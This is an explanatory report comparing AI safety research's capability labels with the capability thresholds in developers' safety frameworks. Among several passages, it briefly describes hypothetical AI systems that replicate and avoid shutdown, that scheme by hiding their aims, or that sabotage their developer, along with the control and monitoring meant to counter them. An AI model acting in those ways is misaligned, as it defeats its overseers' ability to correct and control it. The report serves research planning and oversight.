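# How capability labels in AI safety research match the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

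## What are capability regimes and framework thresholds, and why compare them?

Much research on AI safety concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers who want to keep future AI under human control have to assume in advance what it will be able to do, because a way of supervising a system that writes short programs may fail on one that runs a research project for weeks. They usually express this assumption with a label, such as "transformatively useful AI" or "automated alignment researcher", which means an AI system that does the work of a human AI safety researcher. A plan's capability regime is the range of AI ability its methods are meant for.

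AI developers must instead decide when a model is dangerous enough that they should guard it better, restrict its use, or stop and review. Some try to set those points in advance in a published safety framework. A framework threshold is a level of ability or use at which such a framework calls for further safeguards or review. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework, and nine of them set capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model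 has not yet reached.

Comparing capability regimes with framework thresholds can help safety researchers have a method ready by the time developers need it. The frameworks are the main public record of when developers expect to need something new, so it is tempting to name a research target after a framework's label.

Suppose a team designs a way to monitor AI systems that do the everyday work of research engineers, and announces it as a method "for ASL-4". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a numbered scale created by the developer Anthropic. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term once covered both models and the safeguards around them, but since October 2024 it has covered only the safeguards. Several different abilities can lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If it moved to ASL-4 because a model had become too useful to weapons programs,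 that model might still be a mediocre engineer, which would leave the team with nothing to monitor. Anthropic could also start using AI systems that are capable engineers under its existing ASL-3 safeguards, and a team that was waiting for ASL-4 would then deliver its method too late.

This matters because judgments about AI that does research are close calls. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI-driven research. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage rather than rely on the determination alone.

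### The three main frameworks

Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The company now lists, for each threshold, the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It separately lists more ambitious measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to take alone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each category, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach.

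Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers misuse of models, AI-driven research, and models that might undermine human control. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. In April 2026, the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

### Four yardsticks

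An AI system can be defined by whom it can replace, how much it speeds up research, what harm it could do, or what protection it needs. These are different quantities, and a single document may mix them. Anthropic's table of thresholds uses all four. It has entries for helping with weapons, replacing research staff and speeding up AI progress, and some entries also specify how strong an attacker the industry's security should withstand.

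Whether AI can replace people is the most intuitive yardstick, but it is vague unless it specifies which people, which part of their work and at what price. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and divides it roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble data. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering, so a threshold that refers to engineers could be reached well before one that refers to scientists.

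The same report uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates the work, from a coding assistant to a process that AI systems drive entirely, so two people can agree that AI R&D is "automated" and mean very different things. The definition also excludes safety work unless it makes AI more capable too. Under this definition, an automated alignment researcher is not the same as an automated AI R&D worker, though the two would need many of the same skills.

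An AI that could do a job but cost a hundred times the salary would replace nobody in practice. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both attach a cost condition to their thresholds for fully replacing research staff.

### Research labor and the rate of progress

People who say that AI speeds up research may mean only that it speeds up a single task. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. This is weak evidence about the speedup across a whole job, which consists mostly of other work.

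A broader measure is research labor, the total useful work a developer's staff get done. It can be expressed as a labor multiplier, which is how many times faster the staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it.

The rate of AI progress is broader still. It is how fast AI capabilities improve overall, and labor is only part of what drives it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, name computing power, data and algorithms as the key inputs to modern AI. Researchers who work faster can improve algorithms and data sooner, but working faster does not get them more chips.

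Anthropic gives a numerical example of doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The gains multiply, so the effective scale of its AI grows ninefold. At double the rate, the developer makes two normal years of progress in one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The threefold figure for algorithms is realistic, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report roughly that gain per year for language models between 2012 and 2023.

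If AI doubles only the pace of algorithmic improvement, then with the same numbers, algorithms become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient in a year while computing power still grows threefold, for 27-fold growth in all. Since 27 is 9 to the power of 1.5, the developer makes one and a half years of progress in a year, rather than two. To reach 81-fold growth while computing power still grows threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in the year, which is three times their normal pace. The estimate of one and a half years may itself be too high, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so doubling their labor may not double the pace of algorithmic improvement.

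Anthropic has had to clarify this distinction in its own framework. Its February 2026 policy rewrite referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic revised the text in April to specify progress. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. A high labor multiplier can therefore coexist with an ordinary rate of progress, so a research plan framed in terms of labor may apply to systems that do not meet a threshold framed in terms of progress.

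### Harm

The frameworks are meant to prevent harm, but developers define serious harm differently. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe from significant harm but doesn't quantify either.

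A definition based on harm also needs a baseline, because it depends on how much the AI adds. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a person who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The same test results could therefore count for more at one company than at another.

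The harm a model could do is a poor guide to its ability to do research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which concerns hacking. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds separately for each category, so a researcher who heard only that a model was "Critical" could not tell whether it could run a research program.

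Harm also depends on how a model is used. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, so the same model may meet the threshold in one use but not another.

### Protection and the RAND security levels

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, encode what it can do and are the part of an AI system that developers most fear losing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, compares the cost of making a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing power, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer can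 no longer monitor or restrict its use.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels (SLs), each named for the strongest attackers a system can probably withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has all the controls of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably withstand | Examples of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
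| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers; capable groups that give the target low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | The same states when they make the target a top priority |

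Developers use the scale as a shared reference. Anthropic cites SL4 in its recommendations to the industry, and Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, adding a step called 2+ between SL2 and SL3. However, Google DeepMind borrows RAND's goals but not its detailed lists of controls, so two companies that name the same level may have different defenses.

A security level reflects who might steal a model, how bad the theft would be and the drawbacks of tighter security, so nobody can infer the model's abilities from it. Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for models that cross its thresholds in weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, three abilities with little in common. For cyberattacks, it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but argues that automated defenses could reduce the harm and that tighter security would hold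 back innovation too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the scale from weights to the know-how behind AI systems, so a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how.

### Where developers report their judgments

Developers judge whether a model has crossed a threshold by running tests and weighing the results with other evidence. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Outsiders depend on what the companies publish to learn how these decisions were made.

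The most familiar publication is the system card, which a developer releases with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. For major releases, OpenAI commits to disclosing the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model.

A safety case is an argument, set out so that others can assess it, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind prepares one when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. For its thresholds on AI-driven research, the company requires a safety case before release and before high-risk uses inside Google, such as automating AI research.

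Anthropic's risk reports have a wider scope than a system card. The company has committed to publishing one every three to six months, each covering all its publicly deployed models. In each report, Anthropic discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds, what risk remains after safeguards, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

These reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use, which is their most useful feature for research plans about AI that does research. Toner and colleagues found that developers often use new models for AI R&D before releasing them, so a system card may appear only after the model has been doing this work for some time. Anthropic's reports cover at least any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment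 or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

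## What do the research labels say an AI system can do?

Safety researchers define most of their labels by which people an AI system could replace or how much it would speed up research. None of the labels depends on how much protection a model needs. Only one, "transformatively useful AI", involves harm, and it concerns harm that an AI could help prevent, whereas developers' thresholds concern harm that an AI could cause.

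The labels come from separate essays and forecasts written between 2023 and 2025, and nobody designed them as a single scale. Some pairs still have a clear order, because any system that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, but other pairs have no order.

### 3x AIs and 10x AIs

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed labeling AI systems by how much they speed up research labor. A "3x AI" multiplies an AI company's AI R&D labor by three, as if its staff worked three times faster, and a "10x AI" multiplies it by ten.

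Greenblatt compares the company with one whose staff have only the AI systems that were public in January 2023. He lets the company spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and gives it some time, such as six months, to adopt the system. Without this spending limit, a company could raise its multiplier just by paying for more AI.

He prefers labor to the rate of progress because a chip shortage slows a company's progress without making its AI easier to supervise.

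Greenblatt also guessed that a 3x AI would seem about as smart as a weak junior engineer at Google, though far faster and more knowledgeable, and that it would sometimes do really stupid things. It would work partly alongside people and partly alone on longer tasks, asking for help when needed. A 10x AI would seem as smart as the median engineer at a top AI company. These guesses are much less firm than the definitions. A commenter on the post later suggested that a 3x AI would have to be smarter than Greenblatt had said, since OpenAI's o3 already seemed to match a better-than-average junior hire.

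Greenblatt's guesses about task length show why he didn't base the labels on it. He thought a 3x AI might manage tasks that take a person four hours, and a 10x AI might manage tasks that take two days. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimated that public models could already complete some software tasks half the time, even though those tasks would take a person between a month and several years. They were easy to check and needed no new ideas. On METR's tasks, the length that models could manage half the time was about 20 times shorter. He expected this ability to speed up AI R&D only moderately, because little of that work is so easy to check.

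The labor measure also has a weakness. Companies use existing models to generate training data and grade answers for new ones. One commenter asked whether an older model might already count as more than doubling labor if the new training methods would not work without it. Greenblatt replied that he counts only work that employees would do or typically do. The commenter pointed out that an AI could be mediocre at such work but so good at mass-producing training exercises that it set off very rapid progress. It would have a low multiplier and still be the kind of system that worries safety researchers. A possible fix from the discussion is to count a system if it either doubles ordinary labor or makes overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast, which would bring computing power back into the definition.

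### Transformatively useful AI

Greenblatt and his colleague Buck Shlegeris introduced this label in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They use it for AI "capable of substantially reducing risk from subsequent AIs", for example by greatly speeding up safety research.

This definition is based on a result, so whether an AI meets it depends on circumstances as well as ability. An AI that could solve an important safety problem in a year would be transformatively useful to a company that expected to build much more dangerous systems in three years, but perhaps not to one that expected to build them in three months.

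Greenblatt's more concrete descriptions cover a wide range. The least capable systems he described are about as smart as a decent software engineer and make R&D work ten times faster, with human bottlenecks preventing a larger gain. More capable ones outperform top human scientists at nearly everything. He expected the approach he and Shlegeris proposed to be breaking down by the time AI was slightly smarter than any human. A research plan "for transformatively useful AI" could therefore be meant for AI that does fast engineering work under human direction or for AI that does scientific research with little human help.

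Greenblatt had also thought that machine-learning research might go 30 times faster if AI only turned people's ideas into finished experiments. A critic replied that computing power would run short and that experiments would still take time. Researchers would also need good new ideas every week, because a paper's worth of progress that now takes six months would take six days. Greenblatt came to see a 30-fold speedup as less plausible unless AI supplied some of the ideas. If he is right, very large speedups require an AI that can do both a scientist's job and an engineer's.

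### Labels for replacing researchers

OpenAI popularized the idea of an automated alignment researcher in July 2023 with *Introducing Superalignment*, which set the goal of building a "roughly human-level" one. The company would then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence, that is, how to make AI much smarter than people follow human intent. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, described the same plan of training the automated researcher and then asking it to solve the larger problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

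The methods listed in OpenAI's plan have to work on a system of roughly human level. OpenAI stressed that it was aiming at superintelligence, but the methods were for aligning the first automated researcher, which would then study superintelligence.

OpenAI did not say how to test for "human-level", or whether it meant a typical researcher or a leading one. The difference is large in practice. In early 2026, Greenblatt tried to automate his own safety research with the models available. His setup completed parts of fairly straightforward projects that would have taken a person a day to a few weeks. The biggest obstacle was poor judgment, such as rating results as good when they were not. An AI like this can do much of a junior researcher's work, but it could not be trusted to run a research program. OpenAI's later goal of an "automated research intern" sounds closer to what such an AI can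 do.

The forecast *AI 2027* uses a much more exact label, the "superhuman AI researcher". *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) builds up to it from a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 copies of this coder for each of its human researchers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. These tasks include setting up experiments but not choosing them.

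A superhuman AI researcher meets the same conditions for the best human researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments. The two factors of 30 multiply to 900, so the copies could do the work of 900 top researchers for every researcher on the staff, as long as computing power for experiments did not run out. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a far smaller effect on progress because computing power would run out. Both labels require that the AI could replace people at the work, with strict conditions on speed and cost.

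A superhuman coder must come before a superhuman AI researcher or at the same time, because coding is part of the researcher's job. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first superhuman coder also being a superhuman AI researcher, or very close to one. Otherwise, they estimate that people working without AI help, and with no increase in computing power, would need about four years to get from the coder to the researcher.

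Other writers use the label more loosely. Greenblatt treats it as another name for AI that can fully automate AI R&D, as does Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. But an AI could do that much more slowly than the original definition requires. The forecasters have also changed their terms. Their *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) tracks an "automated coder", which it describes as the full automation of coding.

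### Labels for all remote work

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, uses "transformative AI" (TAI) for something broader. In *The Checklist* (2024), a personal view of what Anthropic would need to do, he defines it roughly as AI that could be a drop-in replacement for humans in all jobs suited to remote work, including AI R&D. He describes this as broadly human-level AI and sets no condition on cost or speed.

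Bowman divides the future into three periods and matches them to ASLs. In the first, the best models are not yet TAI. In the second, they start to qualify as TAI but are not dramatically superhuman in most areas. In the third, they are broadly superhuman. Much of the work he assigns to the first period is preparation for "early TAI", a term he does not define separately.

Greenblatt objected that "early TAI" seems to have two meanings. He would have taken it to mean the first AI that meets Bowman's definition, which would be a full replacement for workers. But Bowman introduces one of his goals for early TAI by describing systems that can "meaningfully automate large parts of research", a much weaker requirement. Greenblatt also thought Bowman's early TAI seemed to pose little risk of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims to gain power later. He doubted this would be true of AI as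 capable as top human experts.

The same problem affects Bowman's second period. Bowman expects AI in that period to speed up research very significantly, but not to automate it enough to improve itself explosively. Greenblatt argued that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably accelerate AI R&D more than tenfold, and perhaps 30-fold.

In his essay, Bowman gives one reason full TAI might have a modest effect on research. He expects that developers won't trust models with free access to their code and infrastructure, so engineers' time will still limit the pace. An AI could then be capable of replacing people but not be allowed to. Greenblatt replied that companies would probably find such restrictions unacceptable, so safety researchers should prepare for AI working in those areas too. Bowman's argument does not explain why he describes early TAI as automating only parts of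 research. Anyone who designs a method for "early TAI" needs to say which version they mean.

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) assumes a level called "Exceptional AGI", meaning a system that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. This is close to the replacement yardstick, but it measures skill at tasks rather than the ability to hold a job. A system could reach this level and still lack a skill that a particular job requires.

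A percentile also describes how good one system is, without counting how many copies a company can run. Google DeepMind argues that AI with human-level abilities could achieve results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish if it ran at much larger scale and speed. The company also sees no fundamental barrier to progress at human level and treats more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for.

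Greenblatt's highest precisely defined level is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TEDAI. It outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast, and costs at most five times as much. The experts in this comparison can use only AI from January 2023, because an expert with access to the AI being assessed could always match it by deferring to it.

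Greenblatt first required TEDAI to cost half as much as a human. He dropped this requirement because AI that good would eventually push wages down and the price of computing power up, until employers had little reason to prefer humans or AI. He later conceded that his definition was unclear about job-specific expertise. He meant to include an AI that still had to learn it, if the AI was better than the experts in every other way.

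### Adequacy and parity

Methods for supervising AI often rely on people staying involved, so it matters whether an AI could keep research going without them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, distinguished two milestones in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026).

AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing all the people would. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would speed the field up.

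Cotra uses farming to show how machines can be extremely useful without being adequate. Without machines, crop yields would probably fall by well over 90%, and without farmers they would fall by 100%. These losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

In this example, a fall of more than 90% means that machines make farms over ten times as productive, which is the kind of gain that defines a 10x AI in Greenblatt's multipliers. But a tractor can't run a farm, and a 10x AI could likewise depend entirely on people to choose its tasks and correct its mistakes. The definition doesn't require adequacy or parity, although an AI as smart as a median engineer might well be adequate.

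The less AI speeds up research, the more independently it must work to reach parity. If AI doubles the pace of research, removing it cuts the pace by half, so AI has reached parity only if removing the people would cut the pace by less than half. At parity, people could still be better at important parts of the work, so Cotra sets a higher bar for "full automation" of AI R&D, which the leading company meets if losing all its technical staff would slow it by less than 25%. Greenblatt sets the bar at about 5%.

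When Cotra wrote, she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that teams of AI agents left alone would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. But she was unsure, and she noted that nobody would test this, since no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR has since estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the gain. These estimates suggest what Anthropic would lose without its AI, but they do not settle whether AI research has reached adequacy, which depends on what the AI could do without Anthropic's staff.

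### The labels in order

The table lists the labels roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column gives the minimum a system must be able to do in AI research to meet each definition or, for the automated alignment researcher, in alignment research.

| Label | Yardstick | What the AI can do | Adequacy or parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Research speedup | Help as much as tripling the speed of a company's staff | Neither |
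| Early TAI, weaker sense | Replacement | Automate large parts of research | Neither |
| 10x AI | Research speedup | Help as much as making staff ten times faster | Neither |
| Transformatively useful AI | Harm prevented | Substantially reduce the risk from later AI | Neither |
| Superhuman coder | Replacement, with speed and cost | Do the best coder's work, 30 times faster and in bulk | Neither |
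| Automated alignment researcher | Replacement | Do a human alignment researcher's work | Adequacy |
| TAI | Replacement | Fill any remote job | Adequacy; parity if cheap enough |
| Exceptional AGI | Replacement, measured by skill | Match the 99th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Neither, but adequacy is likely |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Replacement, with speed and cost | Do the best researcher's work, 30 times faster and in bulk | Parity |
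| TEDAI | Replacement, with speed and cost | Outperform top experts at virtually all remote work | Adequacy; parity if cheap enough |

A few of these rankings follow from the definitions. A 10x AI is more capable than a 3x AI. A superhuman AI researcher is at least a superhuman coder and, given how fast and numerous its copies are, would also be at least a 10x AI. People can do alignment research remotely, so TAI could serve as an automated alignment researcher. TEDAI would meet the definitions of both TAI and Exceptional AGI, apart from the few tasks that "virtually all" leaves out and any job-specific knowledge it still had to learn.

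Neither TEDAI nor the superhuman AI researcher is always the more capable system, although Greenblatt thinks the researcher is "probably below TEDAI". He is using the looser definition of the researcher, an AI that can fully automate AI R&D. Such an AI might fall short of TEDAI because it is poor at vision or at some unrelated profession. But the original definition requires the researcher to be 30 times as fast as the best human, while TEDAI need only be twice as fast, so a slow and expensive TEDAI would not qualify as a superhuman AI researcher.

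A TEDAI may not be a 10x AI if it is expensive to run. Suppose an AI just meets the TEDAI definition and costs five times as much as a human expert for the same work. Under Greenblatt's definition of the labor multiplier, a company can spend only as much on AI as it does on salaries, so it could buy about a fifth as much expert work as its staff already do. Its multiplier would be closer to 1.2 than 10. Greenblatt expects real TEDAI to speed up labor far more than this, perhaps over 30-fold, but he says the figure depends heavily on cost, speed and how well research divides into parallel tasks.

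TAI and Exceptional AGI may also come in either order. TAI must cover every remote job, even if it is outstanding at none of them, while Exceptional AGI must be outstanding but can leave some jobs out. The same is true of an automated alignment researcher, which does safety research, and a 10x AI, which speeds up work on making AI more capable. For example, an AI could be an excellent engineer but lack the judgment to decide which safety problems are worth studying.

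Transformatively useful AI is the hardest label to place because whether a system qualifies depends partly on when it arrives. Any of the other systems might qualify if it arrived early enough to help, but even TEDAI might not qualify if more dangerous AI followed within weeks.

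## Does "ASL-4" name a level of capability?

Anthropic has never defined ASL-4 as a level of capability. In 2023 it published a guess about what an ASL-4 model might be able to do. In 2024 it stopped applying ASLs to models, and in 2026 it abandoned the ASL-4 safeguards standard, which it had often mentioned but never written out. Safety researchers have still used the term as shorthand for AI at roughly human level. Bowman and Greenblatt each published guesses about which ASL their own labels match, but the match depends on the version of Anthropic's policy.

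### The 2023 policy

Anthropic modeled ASLs loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological materials. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) acknowledged that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher ASLs would cover AI systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined the levels only up to ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

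Anthropic wrote in a footnote that an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures. Anthropic also allowed a looser usage, in which an "ASL-3 model" was one whose capabilities called for ASL-3 measures but not ASL-4 measures. Most of the document follows the looser usage. Anthropic classed a chess program as ASL-1. It classed Claude 2 as ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.

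ASL-3 came close to naming a capability. A model qualified if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic planned to test for self-replication with a set of tasks, with the threshold set at a 50% success rate. A model that refused dangerous requests could still qualify, because a thief could remove the refusals with a little extra training. Anthropic counted any ability it could bring out with extra training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

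Even so, the level was a poor guide to what a model could do. Either ability was enough for ASL-3, so one model might know a great deal about biological weapons while another was good at running copies of itself on rented computers. A model could also change level while its abilities stayed the same. Anthropic measured risk against a baseline that left out other advanced AI, so better defenses against biological attacks could move a model from ASL-3 back to ASL-2.

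Some outsiders read the levels as measures of risk. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think-tank paper that compares government guidance with company policies, suggests setting the ASL-4 threshold as a probability of harm. In one example, a model counts as ASL-4 if its risk before safeguards exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year, and the threshold for ASL-3 is a hundred times lower.

For ASL-4, Anthropic offered what it called an early guess, with three possible signs, any one of which might be enough:

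- AI has become the main source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
- A model can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, although people could still stop it with a focused effort.
- A model's weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development program.

Anthropic summarized an ASL-4 system as more capable than the best humans in some key areas of concern, but not across the board. This is the nearest the company has come to describing ASL-4 as a capability. It warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably "bear little resemblance to the final version". The only part of its ASL-4 description that concerns AI research is the boost a stolen model would give a malicious program. Even that boost depends partly on who steals the model, since a group with few good researchers would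 gain more than a group with many.

### Safeguards without models

In October 2024, Anthropic ended the double usage with version 2.0 of its policy, which introduced capability thresholds to determine when Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards and used ASLs only for the safeguards themselves. Each ASL now consisted of a Deployment Standard, which covered misuse by customers and staff, and a Security Standard, which covered theft of the model's weights.

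A threshold could require stricter security without stricter deployment rules, or the reverse. For example, Anthropic might keep a model under ASL-3 security but release it under ASL-2 deployment rules, and the model would then have no single ASL.

Anthropic had to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed one. Stronger safeguards therefore did not prove that a model had a dangerous ability, since a model might be under ASL-3 safeguards only because it was hard to test.

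The new version also changed which abilities mattered. In 2023, a model that passed the self-replication test would have been an ASL-3 model. A year later, Anthropic concluded that self-replication at the level it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards, and it replaced the test with a checkpoint. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to a higher ASL.

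Version 2.0 was also the first to include a threshold for AI R&D. A model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling. Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In either case, Anthropic required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard and expected to need a stronger one, especially for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic was still working out which thresholds, if any, would require ASL-4 safeguards.

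### AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

Five months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split this threshold into AI R&D-4, the ability to automate the entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5, the ability to cause dramatic acceleration. It also added a second threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table shows what each threshold required under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that May.

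| Threshold | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 Security and Deployment Standards expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, plus a written case about misalignment |
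| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate effective scaling | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard; a written case expected |

Weapons thresholds had the same numbers as their safeguards, but AI research thresholds were numbered one higher than theirs. A model that crossed AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, and a model that crossed AI R&D-5 needed ASL-4 security or better.

Anthropic did not explain the numbering, but the "4" in AI R&D-4 may have meant "more than ASL-3" without referring to a finished ASL-4 standard. The threshold went beyond the ASL-3 standards by requiring Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. When Anthropic introduced version 2.1, it said the update clarified which thresholds required safeguards beyond ASL-3.

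A change in version 2.2 helps explain why AI R&D-4 did not require stronger security. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was generally that AI systems working inside the company would sabotage it on their own initiative, rather than that someone would steal the model. Better protection against theft does little to prevent such sabotage. Evidence about the model's alignment and good monitoring of its work would help more, and Anthropic listed both as parts of an affirmative case.

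Anyone who took AI R&D-4 for ASL-4 would therefore have expected Anthropic to need security against foreign intelligence agencies, when it had actually committed to arguing that the AI systems doing its research could be trusted or contained. Safety researchers are much better placed to help with that argument than with security.

A model would cross AI R&D-5 if Anthropic saw or projected about 1,000-fold combined growth in a single year from more computing power, better algorithms and later improvements to trained models. Anthropic estimated that between early 2018 and early 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold. It informally estimated another threefold for improvements made after the main training run. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which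 Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The growth figure referred to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, and gains from extra chips counted as much as gains from better algorithms. It could have reached 1,000 with little help from AI researchers if companies had built data centers fast enough, so it measured something slightly different from the ability in the threshold's name.

In version 2.1, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to define tests for each ASL by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a good argument against using any ASL as a name for capability.

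The ASL-4 standard was still unfinished in version 2.2, the last version of the policy before 3.0. Version 2.2 has detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3, but for ASL-4 it has only a short description of the security goal (preventing theft by state-level attackers) and a plan to add more information later.

### The end of future ASLs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stopped using ASLs to plan for more capable models because the company had found that listing specific controls in advance was too rigid. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, without specifying how they achieve safety. The drawback, as Anthropic acknowledged, is that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

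Anthropic still uses "ASL" for safeguards that already exist, which it calls "ASL-3 protections". If a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as these to more of the model's uses. That threshold is the closest successor to CBRN-4, the only threshold whose "4" had been expected to mean ASL-4.

The same rewrite removed AI R&D-4, two weeks after Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. Version 3.0 has no threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. Anthropic instead addresses sabotage risk through its threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets. It recommends an argument that such systems will not carry out sabotage, similar to the old affirmative case. But the trigger now depends largely on how people use the AI, rather than on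 whether it could do a junior researcher's job.

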